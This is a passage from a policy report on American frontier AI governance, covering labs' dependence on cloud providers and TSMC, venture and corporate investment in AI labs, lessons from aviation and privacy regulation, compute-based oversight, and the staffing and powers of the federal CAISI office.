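The chain can be longer. Epoch AI's 2025 records for a cluster in Abilene, Texas, describe a plan in which Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Under that plan, a regulator might have had to ask all three companies to find out what the cluster was running.

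Cloud companies also run some of the labs' models themselves and sell access to their own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate the machines, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its total for OpenAI's compute. Including them might raise that total by about 25%. If a government ordered OpenAI to withdraw a dangerous model, Microsoft would also have to stop running it.

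### What it would take to change provider

A lab can easily copy a model's files to another company's data centre, but it would also need computing capacity there to run the model. Spare capacity was scarce in 2026, and the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% in the year to May.

The New Carlisle site had over 40% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. To leave it, Anthropic would have to replace about 500,000 H100-equivalents. xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which Anthropic agreed to rent in 2026, has about 300,000. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

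Building a replacement would take about two years, and delay is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre, which is small by frontier standards, and found that opening a year late would cut its lifetime value by about $540 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled. Their model depends on many debatable assumptions, but it helps explain why labs take capacity wherever they can get it soon.

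Software also makes it harder for a lab to switch cloud providers. Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips need different low-level code, so engineers have to adapt and test a lab's programs before moving them from one type of chip to another. Moving between two clouds that both use Nvidia chips is easier. A lab that left a provider early might also owe money under its old contract.

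Labs have tended to add providers rather than replace them. OpenAI first relied on Microsoft and now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic has added CoreWeave and xAI to Amazon and Google. Using several providers reduces each one's power over a lab, which matters because some providers also compete with the lab or own shares in it. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with chips while training Gemini to compete with Claude.

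Every provider just named is American, so a lab that moved all its work from Amazon to Google would still be subject to American jurisdiction. This is part of the appeal of proposals to regulate labs through their cloud providers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown interest in owning more of their compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. If the labs bought their own chips, a regulator could no longer count on a cloud company to know what they were running.

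### The dependence on TSMC

A shortage of chips is the main reason compute is scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute in 2026, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, then packages them with memory using a technique called CoWoS. A shortage of wafers, packaging or memory is enough to delay finished chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain.

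This dependence cuts across the competition between American companies. A lab that switches from Nvidia chips to TPUs still relies on the same factories.

TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026) concludes that American factories still rely on a global supply chain. Chips made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan if they have to be packaged there. Huawei offers no real alternative, since Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

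If a war or blockade closed TSMC's Taiwanese factories, existing data centres would keep running, but American labs would lose most of their growth in computing power. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the chip capacity at the end of that year had been sold during it. American labs would still start with far more chips than their Chinese rivals, and the United States might suffer less overall. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, though that figure covers all chips, not just those for AI.

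## Venture capital and the investments of cloud companies in AI labs

Frontier labs pay for their compute partly with investors' money. AI companies raised $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, or 61% of the global total, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. In 2022 their share was 30%.

Much of the money went to a few companies. The median AI deal in 2025 was worth $5 million, but the average was $35.8 million, and the five largest deals brought in nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the total. The OECD category that received the most, IT infrastructure and hosting, took in $109.3 billion. It includes model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as well as companies that supply computing.

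### Who receives the money and who supplies it

American companies received about 75% of the 2025 total, or $194 billion. American investors supplied $124 billion, or about 56% of the roughly $223 billion for which the OECD could identify the investor's country. Even if the remaining $36 billion or so all came from American investors, they would have supplied about $160 billion, which is $34 billion less than American companies received.

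On these figures, the United States draws in AI capital from the rest of the world, while Britain and China supply more than they receive. British investors supplied $20.7 billion and British companies received $13.8 billion. Chinese investors supplied $17.2 billion and Chinese companies received $13.9 billion.

The OECD's method may exaggerate the American gap. When investors from several countries join a deal, the OECD splits the money equally among the countries, whatever each investor paid. If American funds put in $9 billion and a Japanese fund $1 billion, each country gets credit for $5 billion. A fund's legal address can also mislead. About 2% of the money, for example, appears to come from the Cayman Islands, a pattern the OECD links to differences in taxation.

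The 75% matters more for regulation because the company that receives the money trains the model. A foreign fund's minority stake in OpenAI gives the fund's government little power over the lab, just as Washington has little power over Mistral. Foreign investors have in effect enlarged an industry that is subject to American law.

### The comparison with China

According to the AI Index, private AI investment in the United States in 2025 was 23 times China's. The OECD's figures for venture capital alone give a ratio of 14 to 1.

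Chinese central and local governments also buy stakes in companies through guidance funds, which invest public money in industries the state wants to promote. The AI Index leaves this money out because it measures private investment, so its ratio overstates the difference in total funding. The United States is probably still ahead. To match the American total of $285.9 billion, Chinese state funds would have had to put more than $270 billion into AI companies in 2025, which is more than the OECD's total for AI venture capital worldwide.

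Neither comparison includes what large companies spend on their own AI work. Google funds Gemini largely from its profits, and Alibaba does the same for its models, so venture capital figures leave out some of the most important labs in both countries.

### The record rounds of 2026

Global venture investment reached $330.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and companies in the Americas received over 80% of it (KPMG, 2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion. In the United States, five companies received $195.6 billion, according to a joint count by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). That was 73% of the American total for the quarter, which GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* gives as $267.2 billion.

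Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), a Chinese survey of American venture investment. Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives consistent nine-month totals from another research firm, CB Insights, of $95 billion for Anthropic and $132 billion for OpenAI, the latter including $10 billion from the third quarter. Together the two labs raised about a third of venture capital worldwide and 46% of the venture capital that went to AI.

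AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that investors put into American start-ups in the first three quarters, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). Giant rounds early in the year account for much of that share. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports that AI companies had taken $355.9 billion of $412.7 billion, or 86%, by the end of June. The difference between the two sets of figures implies that they took about $71 billion of $103 billion, or 69%, in the third quarter.

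AI companies received 64% of worldwide funding in the third quarter, according to Crunchbase, which tracks start-ups. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) adds that a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, and that these rounds made up about a third of all funding. The data company Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence raised the most, at $5 billion each, far less than OpenAI raised in March.

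The American share of AI venture capital has probably risen since 2025. AI companies raised $427 billion in the United States, or 86% of CB Insights' world total of $495.5 billion. This share is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different trackers.

### Why the trackers disagree

For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion of venture capital worldwide, KPMG $170.9 billion and CB Insights $187.2 billion. Estimates for 2025 differ more. The OECD, which uses data from the British firm Preqin, put the world total at $427.1 billion, while PitchBook put it at $512 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

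These totals depend on which deals a tracker counts as venture capital and when it records them. CB Insights included $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club. It also recorded OpenAI's extra $10 billion in the third quarter, but the largest deals in Crunchbase's count were the two of $5 billion, so Crunchbase must have put the OpenAI money in another period or left it out.

Trackers also revise their totals as they learn more. KPMG first put the total for the last quarter of 2025 at $138.1 billion, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*, but had cut this to $128.6 billion by April. A similar revision may explain a discrepancy in the American figures. The published totals imply that funding fell by 29% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but *Rocket fuel* (Bishop, 2026) reports a fall of 40%. Moving about $10 billion from the third quarter to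 the second would reconcile them.

The trackers' figures for AI investment are much closer. Crunchbase counted $102 billion for AI companies in the third quarter, and CB Insights counted $103.3 billion. AI's share of the total was 64% in Crunchbase's data and 55% in CB Insights' data, because CB Insights counted more investment in companies outside AI.

### A cloud investment in round numbers

Much of the money comes from companies that also sell to the labs. Corporate venture capital is venture investment by an operating company, such as a cloud provider or chip maker. 虎嗅网 cites a PitchBook estimate that it accounts for 87.9% of the value of American AI deals, a figure that probably counts the whole of any round that a corporate investor joined. In Anthropic's $65 billion round, for example, Google invested $10 billion and Amazon $5 billion, together 23% of the total.

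Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares that make up 10% of a lab. The lab is then worth $100 billion on paper. In the same negotiation, the lab agrees to spend $8 billion on the cloud company's servers over four years, or $2 billion a year.

In the first year, the cloud company reports $2 billion of extra revenue. If supplying the servers costs it $1.2 billion, it reports $800 million of extra profit. The $10 billion investment does not reduce that profit, because the company has exchanged cash for shares of the same value. The lab uses the servers to reach more customers, and its sales rise from $1 billion to $3 billion.

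A year later, new investors buy shares at a price that values the lab at $200 billion. Ignoring the small dilution from the new shares, the cloud company's stake is now worth $20 billion. Depending on the accounting rules, the company may report the $10 billion gain as income too.

Both companies have grown and sold something real. But the cloud company's extra $2 billion of revenue came from its own investment in the lab, which is why critics call such deals circular financing. The arrangement lasts only if revenue from customers eventually replaces money from investors. If the lab spends $2 billion a year on servers and $2 billion on everything else, it needs another $1 billion a year from investors when its annual sales are $3 billion, and nothing when they are $5 billion.

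If sales stall and investors lose patience, the lab cuts its spending on servers. The cloud company then loses revenue just as its shares in the lab lose value. But the deal limits the damage. If the lab collapsed after spending the full $8 billion, the cloud company would still have the servers and would have lost $6.8 billion in cash, which is the $10 billion it paid, minus $8 billion of revenue, plus $4.8 billion of costs.

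The loop can pass through more companies. Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, according to 虎嗅网, and some of those companies buy Nvidia chips or rent them from a cloud provider. Even if all of that money returned as orders, most of Nvidia's sales would have to come from elsewhere, because its revenue was $115.8 billion in a single quarter later that year.

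### The terms of the main partnerships

The best public evidence on the contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to answer questions and hand over internal documents. The companies supplied information until September 2024. The staff removed confidential details from the report, so they often attribute a contract term to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

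For the sums of money, the staff relied on public reports:

| Partnership | Invested in the lab | Cloud spending the lab promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise linked to the latest $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract, but the FTC's staff read internal documents as suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. In one document, a cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the deal. According to another, if a lab could not pay, the cloud company could rent the servers to someone else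 or use them itself.

Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports that the staff cite, so they would profit from its success but could not elect its directors. More than one partnership also gave the cloud company part of the lab's revenue, including, according to press reports, revenue from the lab's direct sales to customers.

Some contracts gave the cloud company influence over the lab without voting rights. At least one let the cloud company's executives consult with the lab, and at least one required the lab to notify the company before making important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Under at least one contract, the lab could not release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud. Federal officials have no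 comparable right under their voluntary framework.

Cloud companies also obtained information they could use to compete. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Others received financial data, technical details or the chance to place engineers inside the lab.

The investments have grown a great deal since the FTC staff collected their evidence. Google's $10 billion in Anthropic's May 2026 round was nearly four times the total the FTC had counted for their partnership. OpenAI, which then used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, now also rents from several others. Nvidia has become a major investor too, with $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, according to 虎嗅网. Later deals may also have changed the rights to consultation, advance notice and revenue, but this is harder to check because the terms are confidential.

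### Entrenched companies and new challengers

Lina Khan, the FTC's chair when it published the report, argued in an agency press release that these partnerships can "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. A start-up without such a partner has to rent scarce chips from companies that have a reason to serve their partners first. In one document the FTC staff read, a company predicted that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models and described partnerships as an important way to get enough compute.

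The staff did not find that a cloud company had refused to serve a start-up for this reason, but they listed the possibility as something to watch. They said their report was not a legal or economic analysis of the market. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from part of the report.

Concentration among investors makes the worry about start-ups more plausible. PitchBook-NVCA found that five venture capital firms raised 73.1% of the new money that American funds collected in the first quarter of 2026. If these firms, the hyperscalers and Nvidia all turn down a new lab, it has few other places to raise billions of dollars.

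Without their partnerships with cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious rivals to Google. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few companies could provide both that much money and the computers to spend it on. Microsoft had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI by 2020, and cloud companies gave some labs much larger discounts than they advertised.

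The results since then favour this argument, at least for models. Google owns more compute than any other company, yet the two best models in November 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Crunchbase, companies founded since 2022 also raised half of the venture capital in the third quarter of 2026, although many of them are not labs.

The case for entrenchment is stronger in cloud computing, where each successful new lab becomes another large customer of the same few providers. If a government banned cloud companies from investing in labs to reduce these providers' dominance, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a major source of money and chips, while Google could still fund Gemini from its profits. Limiting particular terms of the investments, such as a cloud company's right to train on its partner's outputs, would preserve the labs' funding.

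## Does hosting an industry make it easier to regulate?

Most frontier labs, the cloud companies that supply them and the chips they use are in the United States. One might therefore expect the US government to find frontier AI easier to regulate than any other government would. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The labs, their staff and most of their assets are within American jurisdiction.
2. There are only a few labs, so watching them is cheap.
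3. The labs cannot leave the country at low cost.
4. An American rule would therefore bind most of the frontier.
5. A government in this position will build the means to make and enforce such rules.

The final step is a prediction about politics, and it doesn't follow from the others. They concern leverage, and they mostly hold.

### How far American leverage goes

A host government can find out what a company is doing before there is a product to buy. Its courts can make executives testify and its agencies can demand documents, as the FTC did in its 2024 inquiry into cloud partnerships. A country that is only a customer can keep a model off its market, but it has little power over a model that a lab uses only for its own research. Some of the labs' staff and chips are abroad, such as DeepMind's researchers in London, but American authorities can still give orders to the companies that run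 the labs.

A regulator needs fewer inspectors when only a few companies make frontier models, but the models are no easier to understand. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had an office in Seattle just to oversee Boeing. It still approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding the software that played a part in two fatal crashes.

Whether a lab can leave the United States depends on how much time it has. Anthropic could not quickly replace its Indiana campus. But OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and a lab growing at that pace could have most of its compute abroad within a few years by building new capacity there, without moving its old chips. It would still need American chips and probably American customers, so it could not escape American law altogether.

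An American rule would bind the labs that have been first to reach each new level of capability since 2023, but not the Chinese labs that have reached the same levels some months later.

### Market size, capacity and will

In the best-known theory of how one government comes to regulate companies worldwide, the government doesn't need to host them. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules everywhere, even where no law requires it. To have this effect, a government needs a consumer market too large for companies to give up, regulatory capacity (including the power to shut out companies that disobey), and the political will to set strict rules.

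Two more conditions must hold. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than to capital, which can. It must also be impossible or too expensive for companies to make a separate version of a product for the strict market.

The car industry shows how a regulator's influence can depend on sales in its market. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals had little effect on American carmakers because they sold almost no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers sold many cars there and had to adapt.

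Bradford treats the will to regulate as separate from the capacity to do so, and criticises scholars who assume that a government with one must have the other. American history supports the distinction. Until the 1980s, the United States set the world's standards for consumer and environmental protection, and European companies had to meet them. The EU then became stricter, and the United States did not follow, although it still had a huge market and capable agencies. In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford called regulatory power "a conscious choice pursued by a state". The argument that hosting an industry makes it easier to regulate depends on leverage producing both the capacity and the will.

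The theory explains how rules spread abroad, so hosting could still bring a separate advantage. For AI, that advantage depends on the kind of rule. A lab usually trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so a rule about training or testing would affect the model everyone gets. Products are easier to vary by country. In 2024, for example, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. A large foreign market therefore has a better chance of exporting rules on training, as the EU is trying to do with its AI Act, than rules on products. But checking compliance with training rules takes information from inside the lab, which the host can get more easily.

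### Why a few large companies lobby well

An industry with few companies is also better at organising against regulation. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in the 1960s. A weaker rule is a collective good for an industry, because every company benefits from it whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others pay. But one company will gain by paying for the whole campaign if

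F × V > C

where V is the gain to the whole industry, F is the company's share of that gain and C is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose a $50 million campaign would defeat a rule that costs the industry $1 billion. A lab with 20% of the industry would save $200 million, so it would fund the whole campaign itself if necessary. If the industry were made up of a thousand equal companies, each would save only $1 million, and none would fund the campaign alone. The public is even harder to organise. If the rule was worth $10 to each of 200 million people, its defeat would cost them $2 billion in total, but each person would lose too little to justify funding a campaign to keep it.

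Companies that compete with each other can still lobby together. Olson pointed out that companies want fewer rivals when they are trying to raise prices, but as many allies as possible when they want a tax cut. Most trade associations were small. Of 421 in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

Olson thought that small industries had too much influence over narrow questions that mattered mainly to them, such as tax loopholes, but faced opposition from trade unions and other large organisations on questions that divided the whole country. He noted that business as a whole had failed to stop the growth of welfare programmes and progressive taxation. If he was right, the labs' advantage should shrink as more voters come to care about AI. The labs may also disagree about what to lobby for, since one that already meets a proposed standard may want the government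 to impose it on its rivals.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows that a country can host a dominant industry and also regulate it well enough for other countries to rely on the result. According to Reints (2019), *Canadian and European Regulators to Certify Boeing 737 Max Changes*, a plane's home country normally certifies it, and other countries usually trust that decision. An importing country still has to approve the design. *Aviation Certification* (2024), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the importing country's regulator can accept the original certificate, check the design against local standards or certify the plane from scratch. Regulators generally avoid the last option because it is so complex. Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX* reports that, in practice, foreign regulators promptly followed the US Federal Aviation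 Administration.

The aviation industry had good reasons to want a trusted regulator. Its leaders pressed for the first federal air safety law, in 1926, because they thought the business could not grow without one. Later, FAA approval spared manufacturers much of the expense of proving a design safe in each country. American aviation exports to the five largest markets averaged $50 billion a year from 2019 to 2021. AI labs have less to gain from a trusted American regulator because most countries let them sell models without a safety certificate.

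The FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf, and a 2005 programme gave the manufacturers more authority over this work. On the 737 MAX, these employees did not always pass on what they knew about safety problems. The plane's MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

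An international panel concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system (AVweb, *Review Panel*). It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019). The panel wanted to improve the certification system rather than replace it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, was harsher and blamed regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry. FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". Penalties were also small relative to Boeing's profits. In 2015 the company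 agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 enforcement cases, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

GAO found that, like the FAA, the European regulator that oversees Airbus involves manufacturers in deciding whether their designs meet the standards. European officials said they used risk to choose which of the manufacturers' findings to evaluate, whereas the FAA did not usually review the technical basis of such findings independently.

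After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on March 10, 2019, China quickly grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others had done the same by March 12, while the FAA insisted that it had no basis for grounding the plane. The FAA then grounded it on March 13. American airlines operated only 74 of the 387 planes in service, so other countries could keep most of the fleet on the ground whatever the FAA decided.

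When the FAA lifted its ban 20 months later, foreign regulators waited while they checked its work, and some looked to the European agency for guidance. In 2024 GAO reported that foreign regulators were asking American manufacturers for more data than before. Industry representatives blamed this partly on reduced trust in the FAA. So a country can lose the international influence it gains from hosting an industry if other countries stop trusting its regulator.

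The FAA kept a lot of power over Boeing. It took over the final safety checks on new 737 MAX planes in 2019, and after a panel flew off one in midair in January 2024, it limited production to 38 planes a month. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the agency had raised the limit to 47 and was ready to let Boeing do all the checks again, after months in which the two took turns doing them and reached similar findings. *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren* reports that the agency has also held back the newer 737 MAX 10 over a software problem, while Transport Secretary Sean Duffy wanted faster certification. The FAA could tighten its oversight of Boeing without a new law because airlines cannot fly a plane without its approval. No federal agency has a comparable general power over frontier models.

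### Online privacy and the Irish regulator

American companies also dominated search, social media and online advertising, and American authorities had plenty of leverage over them. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. But Congress had not passed a general privacy law when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. The GDPR covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. In the Global Finance interview *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford named data protection as one of the fields where multinationals adjust their conduct to EU rules.

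Europe had fewer large internet companies to protect, which may have made the law easier to pass. But Europeans also had a longer tradition of treating data protection as a right, so it is hard to isolate the effect of hosting.

Ireland is a cleaner comparison because its regulator enforces the same law as regulators in the rest of the EU. Under the GDPR, the lead regulator is the one in the country where a company has its main European establishment. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Campaigners accused it of slow and lenient enforcement, and in 2021 the European Parliament called for legal action against Ireland.

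In two cases, the Irish regulator proposed weaker penalties than other European regulators wanted. In December 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but other countries' regulators objected, and in 2021 a European board made it raise the fine to €225 million. In 2022 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. The board overruled it again in 2023, and the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion.

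Ireland has a motive to be lenient. A few American multinationals pay a large share of its corporation tax, and the Irish government sided with Apple in court against an EU order to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax. However, the data regulator is independent of the government. Its defenders say that the early cases were legally complex and that it has imposed many of the largest GDPR fines. The evidence is consistent with hosts regulating their companies leniently, but it doesn't prove that tax revenue influenced the regulator's decisions.

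Other EU countries could at least correct Irish leniency through the European board. No foreign regulator can make Washington stricter with its labs.

### Regulating through compute and cloud providers

Compute gives a government a more practical way to use the industry's concentration. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large training runs need data centres that hold many chips and use a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Access to chips is much easier to deny than access to data or algorithms. Compute is easy to measure, and a few companies control key steps in making the chips.

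A compute threshold, such as California's 10^26 operations, identifies the training runs that need scrutiny. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision often used for training, and a real run might achieve 40% of that. With 100,000 chips, the time needed to reach the threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Few customers can rent that many chips for a month, and few companies can supply them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines how cloud providers could act as intermediaries between these customers and the government. A provider would verify each large customer's identity, much as a bank does, and record how many chips the customer used and for how long, which would let it estimate the number of operations. It could also try to work out whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one, and report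 large training runs to officials. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

A lab could avoid notice by splitting a training run between Amazon and Google, since each would see only half the operations. Officials would have to combine the two companies' records to detect the run. Cloud providers' checks on their customers also add little when the lab and the provider belong to the same company. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI used about 52% of the five leading labs' compute in December 2025, and much of it belonged to their own parent companies. A government would have to require reports directly from those companies.

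Compute also becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. A fixed compute threshold would miss efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, while a much lower one would cover many harmless projects. A provider that knows how much compute a customer used still cannot tell whether the resulting model is dangerous, so the government needs people who can test it.

### The same labs in five countries

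If OpenAI stayed in the United States but Google DeepMind belonged to Britain, Anthropic to Japan, Meta's lab to France and xAI to Canada, all with their current staff and chips, concentration by firm would not change. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), measured by the compute these five labs use, would still be about 2,200. The HHI by country would fall from 10,000 to about 2,200.

Each government would have full jurisdiction over one lab and some leverage over the other four through its consumers. Each would have to learn to test frontier models or trust the others' tests, as aviation regulators do. Lobbying might become more effective, because a country's only lab would get the whole benefit of any government favour and wouldn't have to share the cost or agree on a position with rivals.

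Suppose a safety rule would cost the labs $10 billion a year and prevent $30 billion a year of expected harm worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States. The rule works only if all five labs comply, because one careless lab could cause the harm. With every lab on its territory, the United States would bear the full $10 billion to avoid $7.5 billion of harm at home. A government that counted only its own country's costs and benefits would reject the rule, even though the world would gain a net $20 billion a year.

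If the labs were spread across five countries that split the cost equally, the United States would pay $2 billion for the same $7.5 billion benefit. Any other host that would suffer more than a fifteenth of the harm would gain too. But all five would have to agree, and each would have to trust the others to enforce the rule.

In practice, foreign customers and investors would bear some of the cost, and governments care about military power and prestige too. The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the models are. If the rule prevented $50 billion of harm, the American share of that benefit would be $12.5 billion, more than the full cost of the rule. If the United States hosted all five labs, it would then have reason to impose the rule alone, while five separate host countries would still have to negotiate.

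## The staff, money and legal authority of federal AI oversight

American officials have jurisdiction over most frontier labs, but they need regulatory capacity to use it. That capacity has five parts (legal authority, information, expertise, money and enforcement), and strength in one does not easily make up for weakness in another. For example, inspectors with a large budget but no right to see a model learn only what the lab chooses to show them.

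The main federal office for frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name in June 2025, and his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

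CAISI's mission also changed. It now concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on comparing American models with foreign ones. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office that tests American models must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

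The page uses the center's new official name, CAISSI, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Most of the center's record dates from before the change, when it was called CAISI.

### Legal authority and enforcement

CAISI has no legal power over the labs, so it can't make them submit a model, answer a question, fix a flaw or delay a release. Congress has not defined CAISI's job in a statute, so any commerce secretary can change its mission with an announcement.

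The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says the bill would let CAISI continue roughly its current work with more stability and a little more money. The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI needs further powers and whether it should leave NIST. A permanent office would probably find it easier to recruit, but the labs could still refuse to cooperate.

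*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that the government may lack the power to access models for safety tests, oversee compute, and run an incident reporting system with subpoena power like that of the National Transportation Safety Board. The memo recommends that the White House first check whether existing emergency laws, such as the Defense Production Act, already grant some of these powers.

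CAISI can test a lab's AI model if the lab agrees, but it cannot turn the result into a binding standard. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where federal officials crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November his administration had not said how it would check on them.

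The federal government has some power to stop a lab. The Commerce Department, for example, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But CAISI, which belongs to the same department and seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, had a marginal role in that decision. Transformer describes the president's advisers competing for influence, and the test results appear to have had little effect.

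### Access to the models

CAISI gets access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements with their developers. It needs no agreement to examine Chinese open-weight models once they are released, so it has freer access to them than to American models still in testing.

Access also varies between agencies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure still could not use Mythos weeks after its release. The institute argues that labs withhold much of what they know about frontier capabilities for competitive reasons, and that policymakers get infrequent briefings that tend to leave out the difficult details.

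To examine a model's internal workings, testers need its weights, the numbers produced by training, and not just the ability to send it questions. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists points out that whoever holds the weights becomes a target for foreign spies. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for such work, compared with 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters. The computing power is therefore affordable, but the building would have to withstand attacks by a hostile state. The memo estimates that setting up a larger centre, including secure computing, would cost $155 million to $275 million.

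### A small expert staff

CAISI's staff are its strongest asset. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Transformer reports that many people consider the team among the best technical groups in Washington.

CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, gives some idea of what its staff can do. Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished testing it 22 days later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The four-month cyber lag is shorter than the one Barry measured for the next version, GLM-5.3. The testers also found that the model would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American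 models did.

CAISI's staff is small, however. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, which according to Transformer is more than three times as many as CAISI has, implying that CAISI has about 30. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 people if it spent nothing on computing or outside experts.

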